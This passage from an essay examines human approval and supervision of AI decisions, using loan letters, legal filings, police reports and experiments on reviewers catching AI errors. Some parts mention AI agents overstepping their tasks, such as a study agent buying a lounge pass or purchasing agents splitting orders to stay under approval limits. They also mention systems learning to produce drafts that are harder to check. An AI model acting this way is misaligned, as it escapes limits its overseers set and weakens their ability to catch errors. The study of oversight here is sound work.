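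Supervision does more for the next applicant than for one who already has a wrong letter. Suppose the system sends 150 letters an hour and the payslip fault makes 4 per cent of them wrong. If the overseer notices within ten minutes, 25 letters have gone out and one is wrong. If she notices at the end of an eight-hour day, 48 wrong letters have gone out, and if she finds the fault in a weekly review, 240 have. If the bank had required an officer's approval, it could have held those letters, although an officer who missed the fault would have released them anyway.

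How much the delay matters depends on whether people can undo the mistake. Suppose an AI system files a supplier's invoice under the wrong department on Monday. On Thursday, an accountant reviewing the week's filing sees that the department is over budget, finds the invoice and moves it. Nobody has paid the bill or closed the accounts yet, so the correction takes only a few minutes. Having someone approve every filing would take far more time than making the occasional correction.

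Even here, the correction works only because nobody relied on the mistake in the meantime. If the department's manager had seen the overspend on Tuesday and cancelled a training course, moving the invoice on Thursday would not have brought the course back.

Suppose a hospital's AI system sets the dose on an infusion pump, and the pump gives a patient 50 milligrams of a drug instead of 5. A later review may lead the hospital to repair the system, which protects future patients. Doctors may be able to treat this patient, but they can't take back what the pump has given. A nurse watching the pump could stop it partway through if she noticed the error in time. A 10-milligram limit set in advance would have blocked the dose without anyone having to notice the error.

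That maximum would not help a patient who needs 2 milligrams because of weak kidneys but receives the usual 5. To prevent this error, someone or something has to check the dose against the patient's condition before the pump starts. A nurse who must approve the dose can do that, but an overseer watching fifty pumps probably can't. The nurse won't prevent the error if she approves without looking at the patient's record, but even a perfect review on Friday would come too late to prevent it.

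Bosch and colleagues similarly conclude that trusting a system on the basis of its measured results works when feedback arrives quickly, but works badly when failures go unnoticed or a single bad output is catastrophic. A bank's wrong refusal often goes unnoticed because the applicant may assume that the bank was right.

### Who decides which actions need approval

The usual compromise is to require approval for consequential actions and supervise the rest. Darapaneni and colleagues separate the two by reversibility. An agent may take a reversible action by itself if it stays within its budget, but a person must first review a payment, a formal notice or the deletion of a record. Every tool with a reversible effect must come with an action that undoes it. They warn that whether something is reversible is a judgment "about the world, not the database", since people may already have read an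 email that the sender recalls.

They also express the choice as a cost. Let *a* be the share of actions an agent takes without review, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and *β* a measure of how strongly errors spread from one unreviewed action to others. The expected cost per action is then

*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

The first term is the cost of review and the second is the harm. Setting the derivative to zero gives the share of unreviewed actions that minimises the total cost, *a* = (*c* − *h*) / (2*βh*), as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. With *β* at 1.5, an agent whose expected harm is 30 per cent of the review cost should take about 78 per cent of its actions without review. If the harm rises to 80 per cent of the review cost, the share drops to about 8 per cent. If the harm exceeds the review cost, a person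 should review every action.

Darapaneni and colleagues present these figures as illustrations, because nobody has measured the harm or the spread in a real deployment. The formula also overstates the benefit of approval, because it assumes that reviewers catch every error and so counts no harm from reviewed actions. If they catch only half, and errors don't spread, review is worthwhile only when the expected harm is more than twice the cost of review.

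Kandikatla and Radeljić sort systems with a grid instead. One axis is how much the AI's output influences the decision, and the other is how bad a wrong decision would be. They recommend that a human make the decision with the AI as an adviser when the risk is highest, approve the AI's output when the risk is medium, and supervise the system when the risk is lower. They assign supervision to automated scheduling of patients' appointments and approval to predictions about which students will fail.

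A person's role in loan decisions is less settled. In one passage, Kandikatla and Radeljić have a person approve credit decisions, but in their worked example they rate bank loans as high risk and have the officer decide. They also want a human to confirm or command a self-driving car's collision avoidance, although Baum and Laux give emergency braking as their example of an action too fast for anyone to step in. Where approval belongs therefore depends on the stakes, on whether a person has time to decide, and on whether anyone could repair the mistake afterwards.

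Several parties could decide which actions need a person's approval. Article 14 leaves much of this decision to the developer, who must identify the oversight measures before selling the system and either build them in or specify what the customer should do. Darapaneni and colleagues want the organisation that uses the agent to keep a written list of actions that need approval, controlled by a governing body rather than a programmer. Letting the agent decide would be risky, because recognising which actions are consequential is still an open problem. A fixed list also has loopholes. For example, two purchasing agents could learn to split an order so that neither half reaches the amount that requires approval, so the limit has to cover their combined spending.

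The organisation knows its own work best, but it pays for the reviewers, while other people bear much of the harm. If the bank counts only its own losses in *h*, it will review too few refusals. It may well also list refusals as reversible because it can always reopen a file, even if the applicant has already lost the house to another buyer. Legislators can correct for this by fixing the line themselves, as the EU did for biometric matches.

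## The view that approval mainly moves blame onto the approver

On the most sceptical of the four views, approval mainly moves blame onto the approver and does not make errors less likely. When a bank decides where to require approval, it also decides whose name will be on the file if something goes wrong. Suppose the credit officer accepts a refusal letter based on a debt the applicant has already repaid, and he complains. The bank can show him that an authorised person accepted the letter, but the file does not name the managers who bought the system and gave her two hundred letters an hour.

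### Asking people to do what they can't

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines, manuals and court rulings on how people should oversee government algorithms. Some restrict only decisions made solely by machine. Others require that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest require meaningful human input. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment the algorithm produces a particular result, which is close to approval.

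Green argues that an agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to catch the algorithm's mistakes. Judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making one, especially if the reasons behind it are obscure, so he expects the staff to miss many errors and overrule some correct results. Meanwhile, the promise of a human check reassures the public, so the agency can use a system that people might otherwise have rejected.

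Green's main example is a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court. It let judges consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their own discretion over the sentence. The court upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that isn't allowed to change any is useless. This slightly overstates the problem, since a score could change the outcome of a few close cases without dictating the rest. But if a court wants the score to affect close cases, it can't also cite the score's lack of influence as the safeguard.

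The claim that people lack the ability is too strong as a general rule. Michigan's unemployment agency once used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds, with nobody involved. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites an audit that found 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a person had reviewed the case. The reviewed cases may have been different, and 44 per cent is still dreadful. Green himself mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that nobody should assume reviewers will catch errors without first testing whether they do.

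Green's point about reassurance applies even when reviewers do their job well. If a city's facial recognition system violates people's rights, officers who catch every false match only make it harder to argue against having the system.

### The nearest person

When an automated system fails, people tend to blame whoever was closest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who had limited control over the system but takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation.

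At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor core. The operators inferred from other readings that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they had acted on wrong information from a control room that other people designed. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident.

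Elish tells a similar story about Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot returned control to the pilots, who misread a stall they could have corrected. News reports focused on the pilots. One report mentioned further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced those on this aircraft.

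The comparison with the bank is weaker because these people were controlling machines, not approving outputs. The pilots had four minutes and twenty seconds, but a refusal letter can wait until tomorrow, so nothing physical forces the officer to act before she understands it. If she has only a score on her screen and eighteen seconds a letter, however, the bank has put her in much the same position as the operators at Three Mile Island, who had to act on readings that somebody else had chosen for them. An officer with the whole file and ten minutes a letter doesn't have that excuse.

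A case from Detroit is closer to approval. Police there arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. Green reports that the police chief and all three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and that the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the investigators, because they chose to use it. That seems right, though it doesn't clear the investigators, since blaming one person doesn't require excusing another. When 96 matches in 100 are wrong, a match is a weak lead, and anyone who makes an arrest on it alone has done a bad job.

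Elish also describes a case in which the operator escaped blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technician's screen indicated that no dose had been delivered, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the public heard about the accidents, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones form most easily immediately after a dramatic, public accident. A wrong refusal letter is neither dramatic nor public, so the officer is more likely to be blamed through the bank's complaints procedure than in a newspaper.

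Elish limits her claim to how the public perceives blame and leaves legal liability aside. Crootof and colleagues report that American judges regularly hold the person in the loop liable for accidents involving robots, rather than the people who designed or bought the machine.

### Several jobs in one signature

An approver may fail because nobody has decided what her role is meant to achieve. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons why a lawmaker might want a person in the loop, and they warn that lawmakers rarely say which they have in mind. The reasons require very different working conditions, as applying five of them to the credit officer shows.

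| Why the bank might want her there | What she needs for it |
|---|---|
| To correct errors | The power to change the result |
| To give the applicant reasons | Insight into how the system reached the result, but no power to change it |
| To slow the system down | Only human speed |
| To preserve her job | Only to be employed |
| To take the blame | Only to be present, even if she is powerless |

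Crootof and colleagues call a person in the last position a "liability sponge", a term they take from Elish and Tim Hwang. A bank can advertise the first reason while providing only for the last. The purposes can also conflict. An officer meant to slow things down will fail if her manager rewards speed. If she has to give reasons for a score she can't examine, she will make up plausible ones afterwards.

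Blame can even make a loan officer worse at correcting errors. Suppose the bank disciplines officers for loans that default but never for turning away good applicants. Her safest choice is then to accept every refusal the AI recommends, because the threat of blame gives her a reason to avoid bad loans but not to correct mistaken refusals.

Still, the purposes don't have to conflict. A doctor with enough time can correct a system's suggestion, explain the decision to the patient and answer for it. Crootof and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should state why a person is involved, or require firms to do so, and then regulate the whole system to serve that purpose. They point to American railway rules that require designers of automatic braking systems to allow for an operator's limited memory and attention.

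### A person who can't say yes

Sometimes the person the public meets has no influence. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes whether a person is in the loop from whether one appears to be. Its example is a clerk at an American motor vehicle office who won't register a car because the owner's proof of insurance is on a phone rather than on paper. The owner argues because a person seems open to persuasion, but the clerk has no authority to make an exception.

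They call this "skeuomorphic humanity". A skeuomorph is a feature that an object keeps from an earlier version even though the feature no longer has a function, such as the shutter click of a phone camera. The clerk's presence suggests that a person can still use discretion, which the job no longer includes. The car's owner wastes his appeal on someone who can't grant it, and voters who see a clerk behind the counter may not realise that there is an automated decision to debate.

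The same could happen at the bank. Suppose the officer must click before each letter goes out, but the bank forbids her to reject a draft. A refused applicant calls the officer, whose name is on his letter. She agrees that he repaid the debt but can do nothing about the decision. Baum and Laux would still count her as in the loop, but Brennan-Marquez and colleagues would not, because they require some meaningful influence over the particular case. Their definition is more useful to the applicant. He would be better off if the bank told him in the letter that a machine had decided, because he would then know to ask for someone who could change the result.

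Having a person deliver an automated result isn't always deceptive. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues accept that a patient may want to hear a grave prognosis from a doctor even if software produced it. The harm comes when people mistake the messenger for someone with the power to decide.

### Skills that wear away

An approver may also start out able to do the job but lose the ability by doing it. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as "oversight degrades the overseer". An officer who only approves drafts seldom has to look for evidence or compare documents, so she gets worse at both. If the bank then blames her for missing an error, it is partly blaming her for an effect of the work it assigned.

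The system may also change, because developers often use people's approvals as a training signal. A tired officer accepts drafts that read smoothly, so the next version learns to write confident, easily skimmed drafts, which are harder to check. This can happen unintentionally whenever a developer counts approval as success without checking whether the approved output was correct.

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both the developer and the organisation that uses the system. A developer could have the officer record her own view before she sees the recommendation, or ask her at important moments what assumption her approval rests on. The organisation could:

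- have her decide some cases without AI, to keep her skills up,
- schedule breaks and rotate staff between tasks,
- drop targets for the number of outputs she approves,
- keep approval away from anyone who benefits from it, and
- plant known errors in the drafts and offer rest or retraining to people who miss them.

The last remedy could backfire. Mitchell and colleagues concede that monitoring approvers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. If a bank planted errors and disciplined the officers who missed them, the remedy itself would move blame onto the officers.

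One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a long plan. That is a real difference, but the evidence that skills decline is still early. Some of it comes from workers' own accounts, and one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite measured brain activity in people writing essays with AI, a task quite different from approving loans. Approvers plausibly lose skill, but it is not known how fast, or whether a few unaided cases a week would prevent it.

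### The person the decision is about

All of these arguments concern the professional. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that research on human control, too, is usually about whether the judge, doctor or recruiter exercises sound judgment with the machine's help. Ji thinks it matters more whether the person being judged can still understand, question and reshape the decision.

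Ji finds a similar gap in work on recourse, which tells people what they would have to change to get a different result. A refused loan applicant might learn that he would qualify if he cut his debts by a fifth. That is useful, but it assumes that this loan was the right thing for him to want, and he may believe that partly because of the bank's own categories.

Ji proposes three requirements. "Existential honesty" means admitting what a prediction can't settle. "Ecological rationality" means fitting guidance to people's varied circumstances. "Counterfactual reparation" means acknowledging and repairing the alternatives that someone lost because an AI-assisted decision went wrong. The third bears most directly on blame, and it exposes a weakness in the dispute over who should take it. If an applicant lost a house because of a wrong refusal, the bank could settle that dispute perfectly and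 discipline the officer without helping the applicant. Ji's argument is philosophical and concerns decisions that shape a life, so it has little bearing on minor errors such as a misfiled invoice.

### Lawyers who sign for invented cases

Signatures carried responsibility in some work long before AI. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign every written motion filed for a client, and a court must strike an unsigned one unless someone promptly corrects the omission. By presenting the motion, the lawyer certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of their knowledge and "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". So by signing and filing the motion, the lawyer gives it authority and vouches that somebody checked it.

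The best-known AI case under this rule is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury claim against an airline. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT for research and put court decisions it had invented into a brief. He wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without checking the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but the rules made the lawyers responsible for what they filed. He gave heavy weight to the fact that they kept defending the cases after the airline's lawyers said they couldn't find them.

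LoDuca resembles a liability sponge in that he answered for research he hadn't done with a tool he hadn't used. But he could have looked up the cases in minutes, and nobody was forcing him to file that day. He just didn't bother to check, which is what Rule 11 exists to punish. He also wasn't the only one blamed. Rule 11 normally makes a law firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations, so a firm can't protect itself by having a junior employee sign.

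The threat of sanctions hasn't made everyone check AI output before filing it in court. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin had passed 500 cases worldwide involving AI-invented material. Many came from people representing themselves, who had no professional licence to lose. The database can't measure how many lawyers do check because of the threat, since a brief corrected before filing never enters it.

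### Police reports that begin as AI drafts

A police officer's signature on a report can help put someone in prison. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, turns the audio from an officer's camera into a draft report, which the officer edits and signs. In *Axon's Draft One is Designed to Defy Transparency* (2025), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that the software kept neither the original draft nor the officer's changes. An Axon manager had said this was deliberate, because stored drafts would create more work for police and prosecutors when they had to disclose evidence.

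Unlike the credit officer, the police officer was there, so he can check the draft against his own memory as well as the recording. But unless the draft is kept, nobody else can tell how much of the report he wrote. Suppose the report says that a suspect ignored an order, but the video shows that the suspect never heard one. The officer could say that the software added the sentence and he overlooked it. That might be true, or it might be an excuse for his own false statement, and a defence lawyer could not find out which.

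California's Senate Bill 524, passed in 2025 and in effect since January 2026, covers police reports written wholly or partly with AI. Each report must disclose that AI was used and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that he has reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The police must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report, along with a record of who used the program and which footage it drew on. Only the official report, not a draft, counts as the officer's statement.

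The saved draft makes the signature fairer to both sides. A defence lawyer can see that the disputed sentence came from the software and ask the officer why he left it in. An officer accused of inventing the sentence can show that he didn't. Comparing the draft with the signed report has limits, because an unedited draft may mean either that the officer never read it or that it was accurate. But the officer remains responsible under the law, which also preserves some evidence of how he used the software.

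### When a signer should answer

Defenders of approval can fairly reply that someone who must sign a decision has a reason to check it. The person affected also has someone to question, which is better than dealing with several departments that each say another is responsible. Removing the signature requirement because signers get blamed could leave nobody answerable for the decision.

Crootof and colleagues say it is fair to hold the person responsible only if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. LoDuca had all of these, as does a credit officer with the whole file, ten minutes and a manager who doesn't mind rejections. Holding an officer responsible for a missed error would be unfair if she had only a score and eighteen seconds per letter, and it probably wouldn't improve the next letter, because she couldn't check that one properly either.

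Her reason to check also depends on how often anyone discovers mistakes. A lawyer's opponent is paid to look up the citations, so an invented case is likely to be found. But suppose that 2 per cent of the bank's refusals are wrong and that one wrongly refused applicant in twenty complains. Out of a thousand letters, twenty are wrong and one leads to a complaint. At ten minutes each, the officer would spend about 167 hours checking them all to avoid one complaint. A conscientious officer might do it anyway, but fear of blame gives her little reason to. The bank could strengthen the incentive by auditing a sample of refusals, so that finding errors didn't depend on the applicants.

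Even a fair signature shouldn't settle the whole question of responsibility. The company that built the bank's system signs none of the letters. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law article on liability for AI products, describes how contract terms that limit liability distance AI makers from the harm their products cause and make injured people less likely to be compensated. It proposes moving liability from the humans in the loop to the humans outside it. In the case of the repaid debt, it would make sense to ask the officer why she overlooked a document on her screen, the bank why its records were out of date, and the developer whether the system ignored the repayment.

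### Justifying the system first

Green proposes a two-stage process that would make government agencies justify using an algorithm before anybody has to approve its outputs. He wouldn't ban all algorithms or leave them unsupervised.

In the first, the agency explains in writing why the algorithm should be part of the decision. Green would rule out some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the system became. For the rest, the answer depends on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision requires. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that require little discretion, and Green warns that too much human involvement might make those decisions worse. An untrustworthy algorithm should have no part in decisions that require a lot of discretion. In cases between these two, people should keep deciding alone unless research shows that the algorithm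 helps them.

If the agency plans to have people check the outputs, it must also produce evidence that they can. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public because those experiments are quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who will do the work. The agency would keep monitoring after launch, for example by tracking whether staff override the system more often for one racial group than for another.

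In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the justification and can reject it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something similar for surveillance technology. City departments must publish a report on what they want to use and why, and the city council discusses it in public before voting.

This would be slow, and an experiment might overstate how well approvers perform, because they are likely to take more care when researchers are watching than on an ordinary day with a full queue. A council could also approve a bad system. A private bank doesn't need a council's approval, but a financial regulator could demand the same evidence before the bank relied on officers to catch wrong refusals.

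The proposal would still change what happens after a mistake. At present the bank can ask why the officer accepted the letter and stop there. If the bank had been required to show beforehand that officers with her workload catch most errors, the applicant could ask to see that evidence. If there were none, Green would not let the bank's leaders blame her for failing at a task they had no reason to think anyone could do. He would still expect an explanation from an officer who had the time and the file but approved the letter without checking it.

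## Experiments on whether approvers catch AI errors

Green wants agencies to show that people can catch an algorithm's errors before relying on them to do so. Researchers usually test this by asking people to accept, correct or reject each of a set of AI outputs, some of which are wrong. The researchers often plant the errors themselves, so they know exactly how many get through. A bank can't easily count the errors in its own files, because it doesn't know which of its refusals were mistakes.

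### Two error rates

An approver can accept a wrong output or reject a correct one, so describing her performance requires two rates. Her catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that she rejects or corrects. Her false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that she rejects.

Suppose the bank's system drafts 1,000 letters and 50 of them are wrong. The credit officer rejects 40 per cent of the wrong letters, which is 20, and 2 per cent of the 950 correct ones, which is 19, so nearly half the letters she rejects are correct. She releases the other 961, of which 30 are wrong. Her review reduces the share of wrong letters from 5 per cent to about 3.1 per cent.

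In general, let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong before review, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false rejection rate. The share of released outputs that are wrong is then

*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Review multiplies the ratio of wrong to correct outputs by (1 − *c*)/(1 − *f*), which is about 0.61 for this officer. If the two rates are equal, the factor is 1 and review doesn't improve the mix. For example, an officer who tossed a coin over each letter would reject half of them, and the rest would contain the same share of errors as before. Frequent rejections therefore don't prove that an approver catches errors. A high catch rate alone also proves little, since an officer who rejects everything catches every error.

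A study's result also depends on whether it counts all mistakes equally. The officer released 30 wrong letters and held back 19 correct ones, making 49 mistakes, compared with 50 if the bank had sent every letter. Her review barely improved accuracy, but it spared 20 applicants a wrong refusal. Whether that was worth holding back 19 correct letters depends on what holding one back leads to, perhaps only a second look at the file.

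This helps to explain the best-known result from earlier research. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) overstates this finding by saying that teams did worse "than either alone", since the teams did better than people working without AI. Most of the experiments predate agents that act for their users. Newer work studies how people approve these agents' actions and whether they can tell when they have missed something.

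### Approving what an agent does

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports both rates for 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI agent through the same simulated day, in which it handled email and a trip to the airport. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

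One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach and wrongly blocked 5.9 per cent of the necessary actions. About 21 per cent of the actions carried out were overreach, compared with the 39 per cent that would have been without their review.

Some of the misses may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had asked it to, but many travellers would welcome the call. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. If the call doesn't count as an error, the group's catch rate rises to about 68 per cent.

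For a second group, of 44 people, an AI model screened the actions first. It let eight necessary actions through and referred the other ten to the participants. These ten were three necessary actions and all seven cases of overreach. The participants approved most of the necessary actions referred to them, but also 46 per cent of the overreach. Blocking everything the model referred would have stopped all the overreach, along with the three necessary actions.

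The remaining 35 people wrote rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who reviewed every action. Automatic permissions were not the main reason, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and approved two-thirds of the overreach when the agent asked. Yan found no reliable difference between the groups in how much control people felt they had.

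Programmers did worse at spotting hidden errors in code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had an obvious defect that failed an automatic check, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect that passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

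Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent and beginners 17 per cent, but those groups had only seven and six people. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. Success rates varied even more by task than by person, from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, so a single catch rate for programmers reviewing AI code would mean little.

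In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking approvers whether they are sure is therefore a poor way to find the outputs that need a second look. Asking how carefully they checked is somewhat more useful, because participants rated themselves more thorough on the tasks where they caught the defect. They also spent longer on those tasks, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 on the tasks where they missed it.

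The experiment also bears on whether anyone can observe judgment. The researchers recorded eye movements, heart signals, typing and cursor movements. Neither the eye movements nor the heart signals reliably separated people who fixed a defect from those who missed it. The clearest difference was that people spent 62 per cent of the time not typing when they fixed the defect, compared with 43 per cent when they didn't. They may have been reading or thinking, but this can't be confirmed from the typing data.

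### Overriding without correcting

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found a different problem in hiring and lending. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each chose between two applicants twelve times.

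The applicants were real people who had earlier completed two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received money from a lender and decided how much to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done in the adding task (for hiring) or the repayment task (for lending), which gave them a small financial incentive to choose well.

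About a third of the participants decided without AI. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a "generic" system that took both into account and strongly favoured men, and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make people more sceptical, as they were equally likely to follow the fair and the discriminatory system. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the discriminatory one, which also produced a bias against Italian applicants.

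Yet these professionals did not simply follow the AI. Even when it gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine, rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode many recommendations but did not single out the discriminatory ones. A bank that cites its officers' many overrides as proof that they use judgment could have the same problem.

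Unlike approvers, who accept or reject a finished decision, participants chose between two applicants. A yes-or-no question might have led more of them to go along with the AI. In interviews afterwards, professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving such guidance and showing decision-makers data on their own performance and biases, though the experiment tested neither.

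A University of Washington experiment tested a remedy. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, sometimes with no AI and sometimes with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. Their choices tended to reflect the bias in the suggestions. Bias fell by only 13 per cent among people who took a bias test beforehand.

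### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Training doctors in AI doesn't fully protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Its suggestions were error-free for one group, but the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes into the other group's. About 70 per cent of the doctors consulted it. Those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

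Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the results don't show that it was useless. The gap between the groups combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice, which the comparison group received. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, comes closer to separating the two effects. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions far more likely. Incorrect advice pushed accuracy significantly below its level without AI, so it led some people away from answers they would otherwise have got right.

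The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

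| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience more than doubled a reader's chance of resisting a wrong suggestion, but even very experienced readers erred in more than half of those cases. According to the review, these figures should not be applied to hospitals, because the system was a simulation with a high error rate. A product that misread 12 of 40 scans would probably lose users' trust quickly.

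*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists of possible diagnoses from a language model improved the performance of less experienced doctors but not of specialists. Much of this improvement disappeared when the model's answers were biased.

In the randomized trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists assessed patients with help from AMIE, Google's medical language model. They reported clinically significant hallucinations, or invented details, in 6.5 per cent of its responses. Cardiologists overseeing the system identified most of these, and the combination led to fewer errors overall. The cardiologists could also question AMIE about a suspicious detail, and it would then correct itself, a check that isn't available to an approver who can only click "accept" or "reject".

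That result is encouraging because the errors were the model's own, not ones researchers had written to deceive people. Many were mild, though, such as assuming a patient's sex. The 6.5 per cent figure may also be too low, because it is based on the hallucinations that cardiologists reported and leaves out any that nobody noticed.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest favourable evidence comes from breast cancer screening, but it concerns more than approval. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to either AI-supported screening or the usual Swedish practice, in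 which two radiologists read every scan.

Screening with AI support detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it. The missed cancers are mainly interval cancers, which appear after a clear scan and before the next one. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of such trials, gives 6.4 cancers found at screening per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 without. The 80.5 per cent is 6.4 divided by the sum of 6.4 and 1.55.

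Screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer in both groups, according to epocrates, so the gain did not come from sending more healthy women for further tests. Radiologists also had 44 per cent less reading to do.

But the radiologists in this trial read the scans themselves rather than simply approving or rejecting a finished AI diagnosis. The software first gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist then read the scans with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, all with decision support from the software, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. This process changed how many people read each scan, which scans received most attention and what the readers saw. The trial compared the whole process with two radiologists working without AI.

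Any of those changes could have produced the improvement. To measure the value of approval alone, researchers would need to compare a group in which the software's decision took effect by itself with one in which the same decision required a radiologist's acceptance, and MASAI had neither group. It also doesn't report how often radiologists rejected the software's false alarms or found cancers it had missed, which would give the two error rates.

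A Korean study, AI-STREAM, is a little closer to the bank's situation because one radiologist normally reads each scan in Korea. The mammography review reports that single readers found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, an increase of 13.8 per cent, with no significant change in how many women they called back for tests. The study was not a randomized trial, and readers still made their own diagnoses with the AI's help.

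These results are compatible with the mammogram experiment that used invented suggestions, because that experiment measured the effect of wrong advice, while the screening studies measured the overall effect of a real system that is usually right. A radiologist who is easily misled by the occasional bad suggestion may still find more cancers over a year with the system than without it. The bank should therefore ask both how much its officer adds overall and how many applicants she fails to protect when the system is wrong.

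### What changes the result

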